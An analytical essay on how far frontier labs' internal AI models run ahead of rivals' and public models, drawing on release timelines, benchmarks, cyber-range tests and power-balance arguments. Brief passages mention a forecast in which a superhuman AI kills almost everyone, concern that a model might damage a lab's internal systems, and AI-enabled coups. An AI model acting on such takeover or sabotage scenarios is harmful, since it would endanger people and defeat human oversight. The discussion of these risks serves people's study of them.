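# Balance among rival AI labs' internal models and balance with the public

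## Balance between labs and balance with everyone else

A handful of companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). A lab usually finishes a new system, or model, weeks or months before customers can use it. In the meantime, its staff test the model and use it to write code and do research. Some models never reach customers. A lab's *internal frontier* is the most capable model it has and uses itself. The *public frontier* is the most capable model that ordinary users and customers can get. *Outsiders* are everyone without access to an internal frontier: most government bodies, the people who defend computer systems, other firms and the public.

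By late 2026, people were openly disputing how far the labs' internal models were ahead of public ones. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, and that people inside were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic mathematician had already used one such model, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

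Labs have ordinary reasons for holding models back. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, mention safety testing and a commercial motive, since selling a model that is good at AI research helps competitors catch up. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep research-capable models internal, and 20% expected public release.

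A few companies hold the strongest systems, and they compete. Whether that competition protects anyone else depends on the meaning of balance. *Multipolarity* is when several actors have comparable power and none can dominate the rest. A *balance of power* is a distribution of power in which others can stop any actor that tries to dominate.

Two more terms describe how leads arise. A *generation* is the step in capability from one flagship model to its successor. *Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Experts disagree about how decisive a one-generation lead is, and the answer varies by field. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four expected effects of AI on cyber conflict and finds no single answer even within that field.

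Recursive self-improvement matters because it can turn a short lead into a big one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, explained why on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay constant, but if growth is faster than exponential, the leader's power increases relative to the others'. Suppose capability doubles every six months and one lab is three months ahead. Its system stays about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If automated research then cuts the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lead makes its system eight times as capable. The same calculation applies to two rival labs and to a lab and its customers.

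### The hopeful argument and its premise

The hopeful argument is that if many actors have comparable AI, anyone who tries to seize control, or simply to attack, will face opponents whose systems are about as good. Those opponents could use AI to find their own weak points first, notice the attack and repair the damage. The attempt would probably fail, and an actor who foresees that has less reason to try.

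Versions of this idea appear in quite different sources. The science-fiction writer David Brin (2026), in *Contemplating artificial intelligence*, wants AI types diverse enough to hold one another accountable. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, makes the defensive half of the case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, compares the situation to police needing cars because criminals have them, though she considers a society that depends on AI for protection from AI extremely precarious.

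In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the forecast gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He thinks that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and virus sensors by then.

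Buterin's software example shows that the hope depends on who has the tools. An attacker who alone has a superintelligent bug finder will find many bugs, but if equally good tools are openly available, developers can find and fix those bugs before they ship their code. He reasons similarly about manipulation, and wants each person to have an analyser only slightly weaker than the system trying to persuade them. He says defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even partly keeps up.

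The short form of the argument therefore omits the premise that defenders have the strongest systems, or systems only a little weaker. The existence of several rival labs with equal models is not enough to make this true. Suppose someone uses lab A's best model to attack a hospital. Even if lab B has an equally good model, the hospital gains nothing from it unless lab B defends the hospital or lets the hospital's security staff use the model.

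Labs sometimes give outsiders early access to their models. Anthropic let partners in its Project Glasswing use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can discover software vulnerabilities on its own, so that they could fix bugs before the public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. This is decent evidence for the defensive half of the argument, but the defenders had the tool because one company chose to share it, and that company also chose the partners.

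Even if the premise holds, two complications remain. First, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a "many-to-one" problem, in which a defender has to secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one success. Where that asymmetry is strong, a slightly weaker defensive AI won't be enough. Second, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a reply to Buterin on the forum LessWrong, notes that the best AIs in the forecast are allied and would also design the defensive technology. They could fail to produce it, or produce a poor version.

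### Two gaps, four worlds

"Comparable AI" can refer to two comparisons. The *rival gap* is the difference in capability between the leading labs' best internal models. The *public gap* is the difference in capability between the best internal model at any lab and what outsiders can use. Either gap can be large while the other is small. Public leaderboards don't directly measure either gap because they rank the models that labs have chosen to show.

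The hopeful argument is most plausible when both gaps are small, with several labs level and their customers close behind. The years before 2026 looked roughly like this. Cotra describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as within a few months of one another, and *Model access for third parties*, an essay on outside researchers' access to AI, argues that delays before release made little difference until Mythos, because models improved so little in a few weeks. There were exceptions. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI had a model that had reached gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition and did not plan to release it for months.

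When one lab's internal models are far ahead of its rivals' but only slightly ahead of what the public can use, that lab becomes the dominant supplier. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a mild case. After its release in March 2023, it topped Epoch AI's index of public models for roughly a year, while the second-longest lead by any model lasted a little over three months. Outsiders then depend heavily on one company, which can raise prices or cut them off. But they have the strongest tool, which matters a lot to a security team.

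When both gaps are large, one lab is far ahead of its rivals and keeps its best model to itself. Cotra fears that a rapid feedback loop in AI research could lead to this outcome. Other labs' systems would be useless as a defence, and people might have to rely on Claude for protection against Claude. She thinks a company in this position could plausibly develop weapons that threaten the US military.

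That leaves a small rival gap with a large public gap, which is what Mills's sources describe if the leading labs are indeed level. The labs can watch, imitate and perhaps restrain one another, while a ministry or a bank has nothing to match any of them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes such a future in a fictional scenario. Two firms, Apex and Paradox, propose to merge, and citizens ask their AI advisers whether they should support it. Most of those advisers are weaker versions of Apex's or Paradox's own models, and they argue persuasively in favour.

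### Why an average hides the difference

In this example with invented numbers, each lab's score is that of its best internal model, while the government's and the security team's scores are those of the best model each can use.

| | Labs level, outsiders behind | One leader that sells its best | Everyone close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Lab B | 98 | 75 | 84 |
| Lab C | 96 | 70 | 83 |
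| Government | 68 | 96 | 82 |
| Security team | 70 | 96 | 82 |
| Open-weight model | 66 | 61 | 82 |
| **Mean score** | **83** | **83** | **83** |
| Rival gap (A minus C) | 4 | 30 | 2 |
| Public gap (A minus best outsider) | 30 | 4 | 3 |

The mean is 83 in every column. Suppose hospital software has a flaw that only a model scoring 80 or more can find. When everyone is close, all six can find it, and somebody will presumably report it. When one leader sells its best model, the security team finds the flaw, although labs B and C cannot with their own models. When the labs are level and outsiders are behind, three companies can find the flaw, but the people responsible for fixing it cannot. Lab A's 100 then raises the mean without helping the security team find the flaw.

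Averaging the two gaps doesn't help either. The average is 17 in both the first and second columns, even though they describe nearly opposite situations for the security team. Looking only at the gap between labs is also misleading, because the first column (a rival gap of 4) and the last (a gap of 2) would seem nearly identical. A model can be strong at mathematics and mediocre at something else, so a single score simplifies real capability, but that is a reason to compare the gaps field by field rather than average them.

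### Who stands where in December 2026

Mills reports that two labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, hold much stronger models than they sell. Google is either level with them or just behind, and outsiders can't easily tell which. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #192* that Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped a new benchmark index, before anyone outside the company could use it.

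The next group is the developers of *open-weight models*, who publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) among the main developers. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That comparison uses closed models available to the public, so the gap to the labs' internal models is larger by however far those are ahead of the public ones. Open-weight models are still strong enough to matter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

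Governments have authority over the labs but mostly lack comparable models. In June, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) described investors' alarm at the prospect of government control over release dates. In July, *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reported that US officials were debating protocols for labs to follow before releasing their most powerful models. Such rules apply at release, so they may never apply to a model that stays inside the lab. Ordinary users have access to the most capable public models, with safeguards that block some kinds of work. In June, Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5 to the public but at first supplied Claude Mythos 5 only through Project Glasswing.

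### Safer than one lab, or still a small club

One response is that several labs are much safer than one. A lone leader could abuse its position without anyone being able to notice, let alone resist. If two or three labs are level, at least one other company has systems that can check the leader's claims and products that a government can buy instead. 80,000 Hours concedes that power might stay distributed by default if automated research doesn't give any one developer a large and lasting lead. Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level as a remedy, but she sees a drawback, because a tighter race leaves less time to make the systems safe.

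The opposing answer is that power shared among several labs is still held by a small group. 80,000 Hours also makes this case, arguing that most of the power to earn money and get things done could end up with the few organisations that have the best AI. Supporters of open-weight models make the argument most forcefully. They value such models because no single company can decide who uses them, and critics of stricter rules such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that safety regulation could entrench the largest firms, as Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Amodei gives the labs' side a serious reply, arguing that a developer who has released a model's weights can no longer revoke access or prevent misuse.

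These two camps are partly using different baselines. Having three labs can easily be better than having one, and still much worse than a world in which hospitals, ministries and software developers have systems nearly as good as the labs' own. The camps actually disagree about whether restraint between labs protects anyone else. Lab B has a strong interest in stopping lab A from attacking it or dominating the market, but a much weaker interest in protecting a hospital that buys from neither.

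## How far internal models run ahead of what outsiders can use

Labs have usually released their models eventually, so a hospital that has nothing to match lab A's internal model today may have something similar next year. Its disadvantage until then depends on how long it waits and how much the labs' internal models improve in the meantime.

### The stages of access

People inside a lab learn what a model can do before anyone works with it, because they test versions of it during training. Staff then get an early version to use, often while training and safety work continue. Outside testers may examine the model next, followed by selected partners and then paying customers. In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya wrote that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside the company before release.

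Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports early signs in training that the model would be unusually capable. The company worried that it might damage internal systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not sell Mythos Preview generally, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners in Project Glasswing could use it only for cybersecurity. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations had access, and TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches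 derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that this later grew to several hundred.

Ordinary customers got access on 9 June, fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff, through Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards, and rates Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers Fable users' questions about cybersecurity and most topics in biology and chemistry. Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US export control directive. By September it was selling an upgrade, Fable 5.1.

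How long outsiders waited depended on what they wanted to do. A programmer writing ordinary code waited fifteen weeks and then got nearly the same capability as the partners. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the fallback to Opus, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. But a hospital security team outside the partner programme, trying to find out how an attacker could break in, was still getting its answers from Opus 4.8. It had to wait until Anthropic accepted it as a partner or loosened the safeguards. By November, organisations could apply for the less restricted version through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

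Fifteen weeks is the delay for only one model. When Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic said it expected more capable models in the coming months. Customers could then use what staff had been using in February, but staff may already have been using something newer.

Outsiders get open weights last, and usually from a different company. A ministry that can't send its data to an American lab has to wait until a developer such as Moonshot AI or Z.ai reaches the same level of capability. OpenAI has published weights too, but not those of its best models. In August 2025 it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, and the open model scores about nine points lower on Epoch AI's capability index.

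### Mathematics models that stayed inside

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, it held back a model that was stronger at mathematics and had reached gold-medal level in the mathematics olympiad. Delaney and Acharya called such delays an "adaptation buffer" and saw a possible benefit in them, because security firms could use an unreleased model to fix flaws before attackers got anything as good. Anthropic did roughly this through its partner programme eight months later.

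A much larger case came in early October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid service. That suggests lack of access to the model held outsiders back more than the cost of running it.

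In late November, Mills still described both OpenAI's mathematics model and the version of Claude behind the Riemann proof as unreleased. The lag for OpenAI's model was therefore at least seven weeks, and probably more, since the company must have been running it for some time before October.

The papers are strong evidence that OpenAI's internal model is very good at mathematics, but weaker evidence of how far it is ahead of the best public model. To measure that, someone would have to give the public model the same 4,000 problems and the same computing time, and count how many it solves. A lead in mathematics also may not carry over to other tasks, such as finding software flaws.

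### What the published measurements compare

Most published figures measure how far open-weight models trail closed models that customers can already buy, not how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Epoch AI, for example, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. On its index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the average difference was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

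For example, Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, had been on sale since November, so closed models had passed Kimi K2.6's level at least five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6's release, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, almost 8 points higher than Kimi K2.6. A single pair of models is weak evidence, though, because individual scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range is 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

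Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points, open-weight models appear to trail closed ones by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions and by four to six months on public tests. Each lag runs from the date a closed model first passes a given score to the date an open-weight model passes it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. This method counts only the gaps that open-weight models have since closed, so it measures how long ago closed models reached the level open-weight models have now. It doesn't show how long open-weight models will take to match today's best.

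The secret tests are probably more accurate, because developers tend to train on material that resembles the public ones, intentionally or not. But part of the difference may come from how the tests are run. Testers often use outside hosting companies to run open-weight models so that their questions stay private, and those companies' copies sometimes perform slightly worse.

A single number also doesn't show which tasks the models can do. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that open-weight developers can keep up on coding tests partly because they buy training material at a steep discount after the leading US labs have paid full price. He expects them to struggle more in specialised work such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the data are more private and there are almost no good tests.

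The labs' internal lead adds to both figures. If fifteen weeks is the typical delay between internal use and sale, an organisation that relies on open weights is about seven and a half months behind the labs' own staff by Epoch AI's average, and closer to a year behind by the secret tests.

At least one outside group, the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, has examined internal models directly. It had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for an assessment that ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. But the companies took part voluntarily, could remove non-public information about themselves and could withdraw without anyone being told. METR also acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities. The assessment is therefore little help in estimating how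 far apart the companies' internal models are, or how far those models are ahead of what the public can use.

The claim of a large internal lead in late 2026 rests mostly on Mills's reporting. Her sources also said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. If a lab holds back a model until an open safety problem is solved, no one can say how long outsiders will wait for it. Her report includes no test scores, though, and employees who fear a technology may overestimate it. The companies didn't dispute the gap in their replies. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

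A more sceptical estimate puts the internal lead at weeks to a few months, and the dated cases support it. Mythos took fifteen weeks to reach customers in some form. Epoch AI's data date the publication of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and the release of the version customers could use to 16 April 2025, just under seventeen weeks later. Frequent upgrades, such as Anthropic's releases in June, September and November 2026, don't show that the lag is short, because a lab could release a new model every two months and still have used each one internally for half a year.

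Mills's sources and the sceptics could both be right, because a model only three months ahead may be far more powerful if the lab made enough progress in that time.

### Why months mislead

Converting a lag into a difference in capability requires the speed of progress:

**gap in doublings = lag ÷ doubling time**

The doubling time is how long capability takes to double. The ratio between the two models' capabilities is 2 raised to the number of doublings in the lead. In the earlier example, a three-month lead was half a doubling when capability doubled every six months, and three doublings when it doubled every month.

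| Lag | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 64 |

The gap between a lab's internal models and its public ones can widen without the lab becoming more secretive. Suppose a lab always spends three months on safety tests before release. If capability doubles every six months, the lab's best internal model will be about 1.4 times as capable as the model it is releasing. If capability doubles every month, it will be eight times as capable. To keep the ratio at 1.4, the lab would have to finish its tests in about two weeks.

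If the pace changes during the lag, the total number of doublings is the sum of those in each part. Six weeks at the slow pace and six at the fast one come to about 1.75 doublings, or a factor of 3.4.

Monthly doubling is hypothetical. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is compressing two years of progress into one, which would only halve the doubling time, for example from six months to three. In April 2026 the company concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet this threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

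The formula also requires capability to be a quantity that can meaningfully double and that grows by a steady percentage. The length of task a model can complete comes close. METR measures this by how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model finishes half the time. In August 2025 Delaney and Acharya cited around two hours for GPT-5, with a doubling time of roughly seven months. On that trend, a fifteen-week lead would turn two hours into about two hours and fifty minutes, which seems too small a gain to put the leading model in a different class.

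Benchmark scores don't fit the formula. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly can't double its score. The zero point on Epoch AI's index is arbitrary, so a model at 159 isn't meaningfully 6% more capable than one at 150. Differences between scores are informative, but they convert poorly into months. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 eight and a half months apart, and their scores differ by about 8 points. For open-weight models in 2026, about the same difference corresponded to an average lag of four months.

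Progress is also less steady than a formula with a constant doubling time implies. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above its previous trend, and attributed them to something other than AI speeding up research. When Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, the best Claude model on sale was Opus 4.6. Just after such a jump, a calculation based on the average pace will understate how far behind the public is.

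### Why the gap might grow

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the public will fall further behind the labs. He expects each month of lag to mean a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up. He also expects the lag itself to grow, because the leading lab will lose more and gain less by releasing a model.

Much of the work of releasing a model is tedious. Before release, a lab has to build classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests for misuse), design an interface, set up secure deployment with cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model for things customers want but its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. Patel argues that this work slows the research loop that a lab in a race cares about most.

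Patel also sees a political risk in releasing models. He thinks AI is probably only a year or two from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish. If every release then threatens another group of workers, labs may fear a backlash from governments or the public. A model kept inside the company provokes much less reaction.

The benefits of public release, meanwhile, fall. Patel argues that a lab will earn much more in the long run by being first to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than by selling a bit more access to today's models. As evidence, he cites a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness, in a passage that *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes with approval. According to the letter, Anthropic itself now accounts for roughly a third of all Claude usage, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. By the letter's estimate,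 more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments or its own use of Claude. Patel concludes that these companies are in the business of recursive self-improvement and happen to serve users on the way. He proposes a rule to tie internal use to public release, but his forecast assumes no such rule.

The letter's figures support him less than they seem to. Anthropic's share of Claude usage could rise from 10% to a third while customers used Claude as much as before, if internal use grew to four and a half times its earlier level. Customers also still benefit from computing power spent on training if Anthropic later sells the resulting model. The figures do show that Anthropic has become one of Claude's biggest users. That gives it a growing reason to care about how good Claude is at AI research, and customers' needs may come second when computing power is short.

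The Fable launch already shows some of the costs Patel lists. Anthropic spent the months after April building safeguards, which it admitted were stricter than ideal and sometimes caught harmless requests. It also warned that demand would be hard to predict, and planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks until it had enough capacity to restore access.

### Reasons to keep releasing

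Revenue is the strongest pressure on labs to keep improving their public models. Training is very expensive, and Lambert argues that Anthropic and OpenAI need a clear lead in performance to keep their revenue growing, because many business customers would switch to a much cheaper open-weight model if it were good enough. If the labs stopped improving what they sell, open-weight models would catch up in about four months on Epoch AI's average, or eight to ten months on the secret tests.

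Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 fits this better than it fits Patel's forecast. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and by November Fable 5.2 was another 20% cheaper per token (the small chunk of text by which labs charge). Releasing three versions in five months suggests that the company still badly wants customers. But Patel describes incentives that grow as AI takes over more of the research, so a few months of energetic selling are only modest evidence against his forecast.

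Rivals' releases also push labs to release their own models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 appeared, Anthropic said it beat competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on all benchmarks. That gave any competitor holding back a better model a reason to sell it. This pressure is limited, however, because a lab can win customers with a model only slightly better than the best one on the market. If all the leading labs hold back their strongest models, none of them loses business to the others.

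Pressure from open-weight developers could also weaken if labs withhold their strongest models. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a method called distillation, which Fable 5's safeguards are meant to detect and block. Outsiders can't distil an unreleased model. Lambert warns against treating distillation as the main reason Chinese labs keep up, so withholding models would probably slow those labs rather than stop them.

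Recruitment is a weaker reason to release. Good researchers want to work where the best models are, and a lab that seems to have fallen behind will struggle to hire them. But a lab can show that its model is strong without releasing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the October papers "the beginning, not the completion". That statement could encourage other mathematicians to apply to OpenAI, even though they could not use the model from outside the company.

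Labs may also find ways to earn money from a model without releasing it. Mills describes a possible arrangement in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders get access through products for business, science and mathematics. A hospital could then pay lab A to search its software for flaws. The hospital would benefit from the strongest model but have nothing comparable to check the results with, and lab A would decide which searches to offer.

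## What keeps rival labs' private models level, and what could separate them

If lab A searches a hospital's software for flaws, the hospital can pay lab B to check the work. The check is much less useful if lab B's private model is far behind lab A's. Very few outsiders can test the labs' private models, so most of the evidence about them comes from the models the labs sell.

### How close the leaders look

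Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine benchmarks of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability into its Intelligence Index. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50. By mid-November all three companies had newer models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's latest model a score of 65. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above its predecessor, so at about 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Meta was near the front on cost but not on score.

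Which of the top two ranks first depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity, although they thought it was bad at software engineering.

Only a few labs are nearly level. In October the top open-weight developer, Moonshot AI, was 12 points behind the leader. The gap had been three points on the previous version of the index, which relied more on public test questions.

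Google's scores are a good reason to distrust this kind of evidence. Argon had 50 points and Carbon has 60, yet Mowshowitz notes that Google announced them only two weeks apart. Google can hardly have gained ten points in that time, so it had probably already built most of Carbon when it launched Argon. In mid-October, Google's products would have suggested it was well behind OpenAI, even though its private models may have been about level with OpenAI's.

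Close public scores are also easy to mistake for evidence that private models are level. If a lab sells only enough capability to beat its rivals' products, public scores will stay close however far apart the private models are.

Government testing offers a second way to compare rival models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second later that month. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April that anyone could already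 use GPT-5.5, while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos.

Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in the week of 20 April. On this measure, OpenAI was therefore probably no more than about two months behind, and less if its staff had GPT-5.5 well before customers did.

The tie ended when Anthropic gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 managed 3 of 10 in the same round. The new version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that a notable jump in capability doesn't always need a new release. A comparison between two labs can therefore go out of date even if neither model's name changes.

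There is no comparison yet between rival labs' models on the hardest cyber range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into a better-secured network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI expects to test other labs' models later. For now, Anthropic's and Google's models could be level with OpenAI's two newer models, ahead of them or as far behind as GPT-5.6 Sol.

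Mathematical results give outsiders a rare look at models that they cannot use. In early October, OpenAI published its 722 papers by an unreleased model. About six weeks later, on 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Their result was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

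Both companies have private systems that do historic mathematics, but this is little evidence of how the systems compare, because the two labs mostly worked on different problems, with unknown amounts of computing power and different amounts of human help. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that he contributed more before that.

Announcement dates are also only a rough guide to when a lab made a discovery. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) reports that Alpöge made his discovery on a Sunday night and, because the company was about to list its shares, asked Amodei whether he could announce it. He announced it that Friday. A delay of a few days hardly matters, but a lab could hold back a result for months in the same way. The public might therefore have seen much the same sequence of announcements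 even if one lab had been a full generation ahead in mathematics.

### What helps a lab catch up

The leaders have stayed close for several years, which suggests that something keeps them from separating. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is the most careful analysis of what that might be, though it covers a harder case, whether Chinese and open-weight developers can keep up with US labs that have about ten times as much computing power. A lab with less can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or distil the leaders' models by training on their answers. Each of these closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

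Epoch AI doubts that followers will out-invent the leaders. Scarce chips push followers to be more efficient, and DeepSeek has produced some notable methods. But testing ideas takes a lot of compute, and some inventions help more at larger scale. Copying helps, but Epoch AI doubts that it can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Training on a leader's answers could shrink that difference severalfold. Overall, Epoch AI thinks that these methods together probably fall short and that compute matters most.

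Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are much closer to one another in compute than any of them is to a company like MiniMax. Help that is too weak to close a tenfold gap may be enough to close the small gaps among the three. But some of that help, though not all, depends on labs releasing their best models.

**Staff moves.** Researchers who change jobs bring a sense of which ideas worked and which wasted time. Epoch AI mentions gossip as another way ideas spread. The leading labs can outbid almost everyone else for these researchers. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, roughly twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for prices. Knowledge can spread this way without a public release, because people who helped train a private model know how it was done.

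Automating research is a bigger threat than secrecy to the flow of knowledge between labs when staff change jobs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that labs could replace their human researchers with AI systems, and that only senior leaders might then have access to the strongest models. Few people would then know anything useful to a rival, and the rival couldn't hire the AI systems that had replaced the researchers.

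**Published ideas.** A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Even a lab that understood a rival's method at once would have to train a new model, which Epoch AI estimates would take perhaps three months, and the leader would keep improving its own models in the meantime.

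This channel would mostly close if labs kept their best models private, since a detailed paper would reveal much of what they wanted to protect. Academic papers and open-weight models would still be available to all the leading labs. Some secrets would also get out by accident or theft. In October, Mowshowitz reported that security testers had got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages through flaws in other companies' software. A rival or a foreign government might do the same without disclosing it.

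Once one lab has a breakthrough, others know that it is possible and that the effort is worth making. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs followed within months, some with several times less training compute.

Just hearing about a rival's result can help a lab keep up. OpenAI can't use the version of Claude behind the Riemann proof, but it knows that at least one lab has found a way to build such a model. This effect lasts as long as labs announce what their private models do, and they have reasons to, such as impressing recruits and investors. A lab that kept its results secret to protect its lead would give up those benefits.

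**Copying from released models.** Distillation is the strongest of the three methods in Epoch AI's analysis, and it needs little data. About four billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected a hundred billion from Claude. A copy of R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 71.5% for the original. The smallest copy, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 33.8%. Even a good copy can perform worse than expected on tasks outside the tests its developers had in mind, and to produce strong reasoning, a lab still needs to do its own training by trial and error.

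Secrecy would close this channel, but the leading labs would lose less than open-weight developers, because they rely more on their own research.

The leading labs get chips and money from overlapping suppliers and investors, and sometimes from each other. Mowshowitz lists a $63 billion debt deal for Anthropic to pay for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, so a rival's hardware helps keep Anthropic at the front. Anthropic's stock market debut in November was the most valuable in history, according to Golden. A lab can buy chips without selling its best model, though it may find it harder to raise the money with less to show investors.

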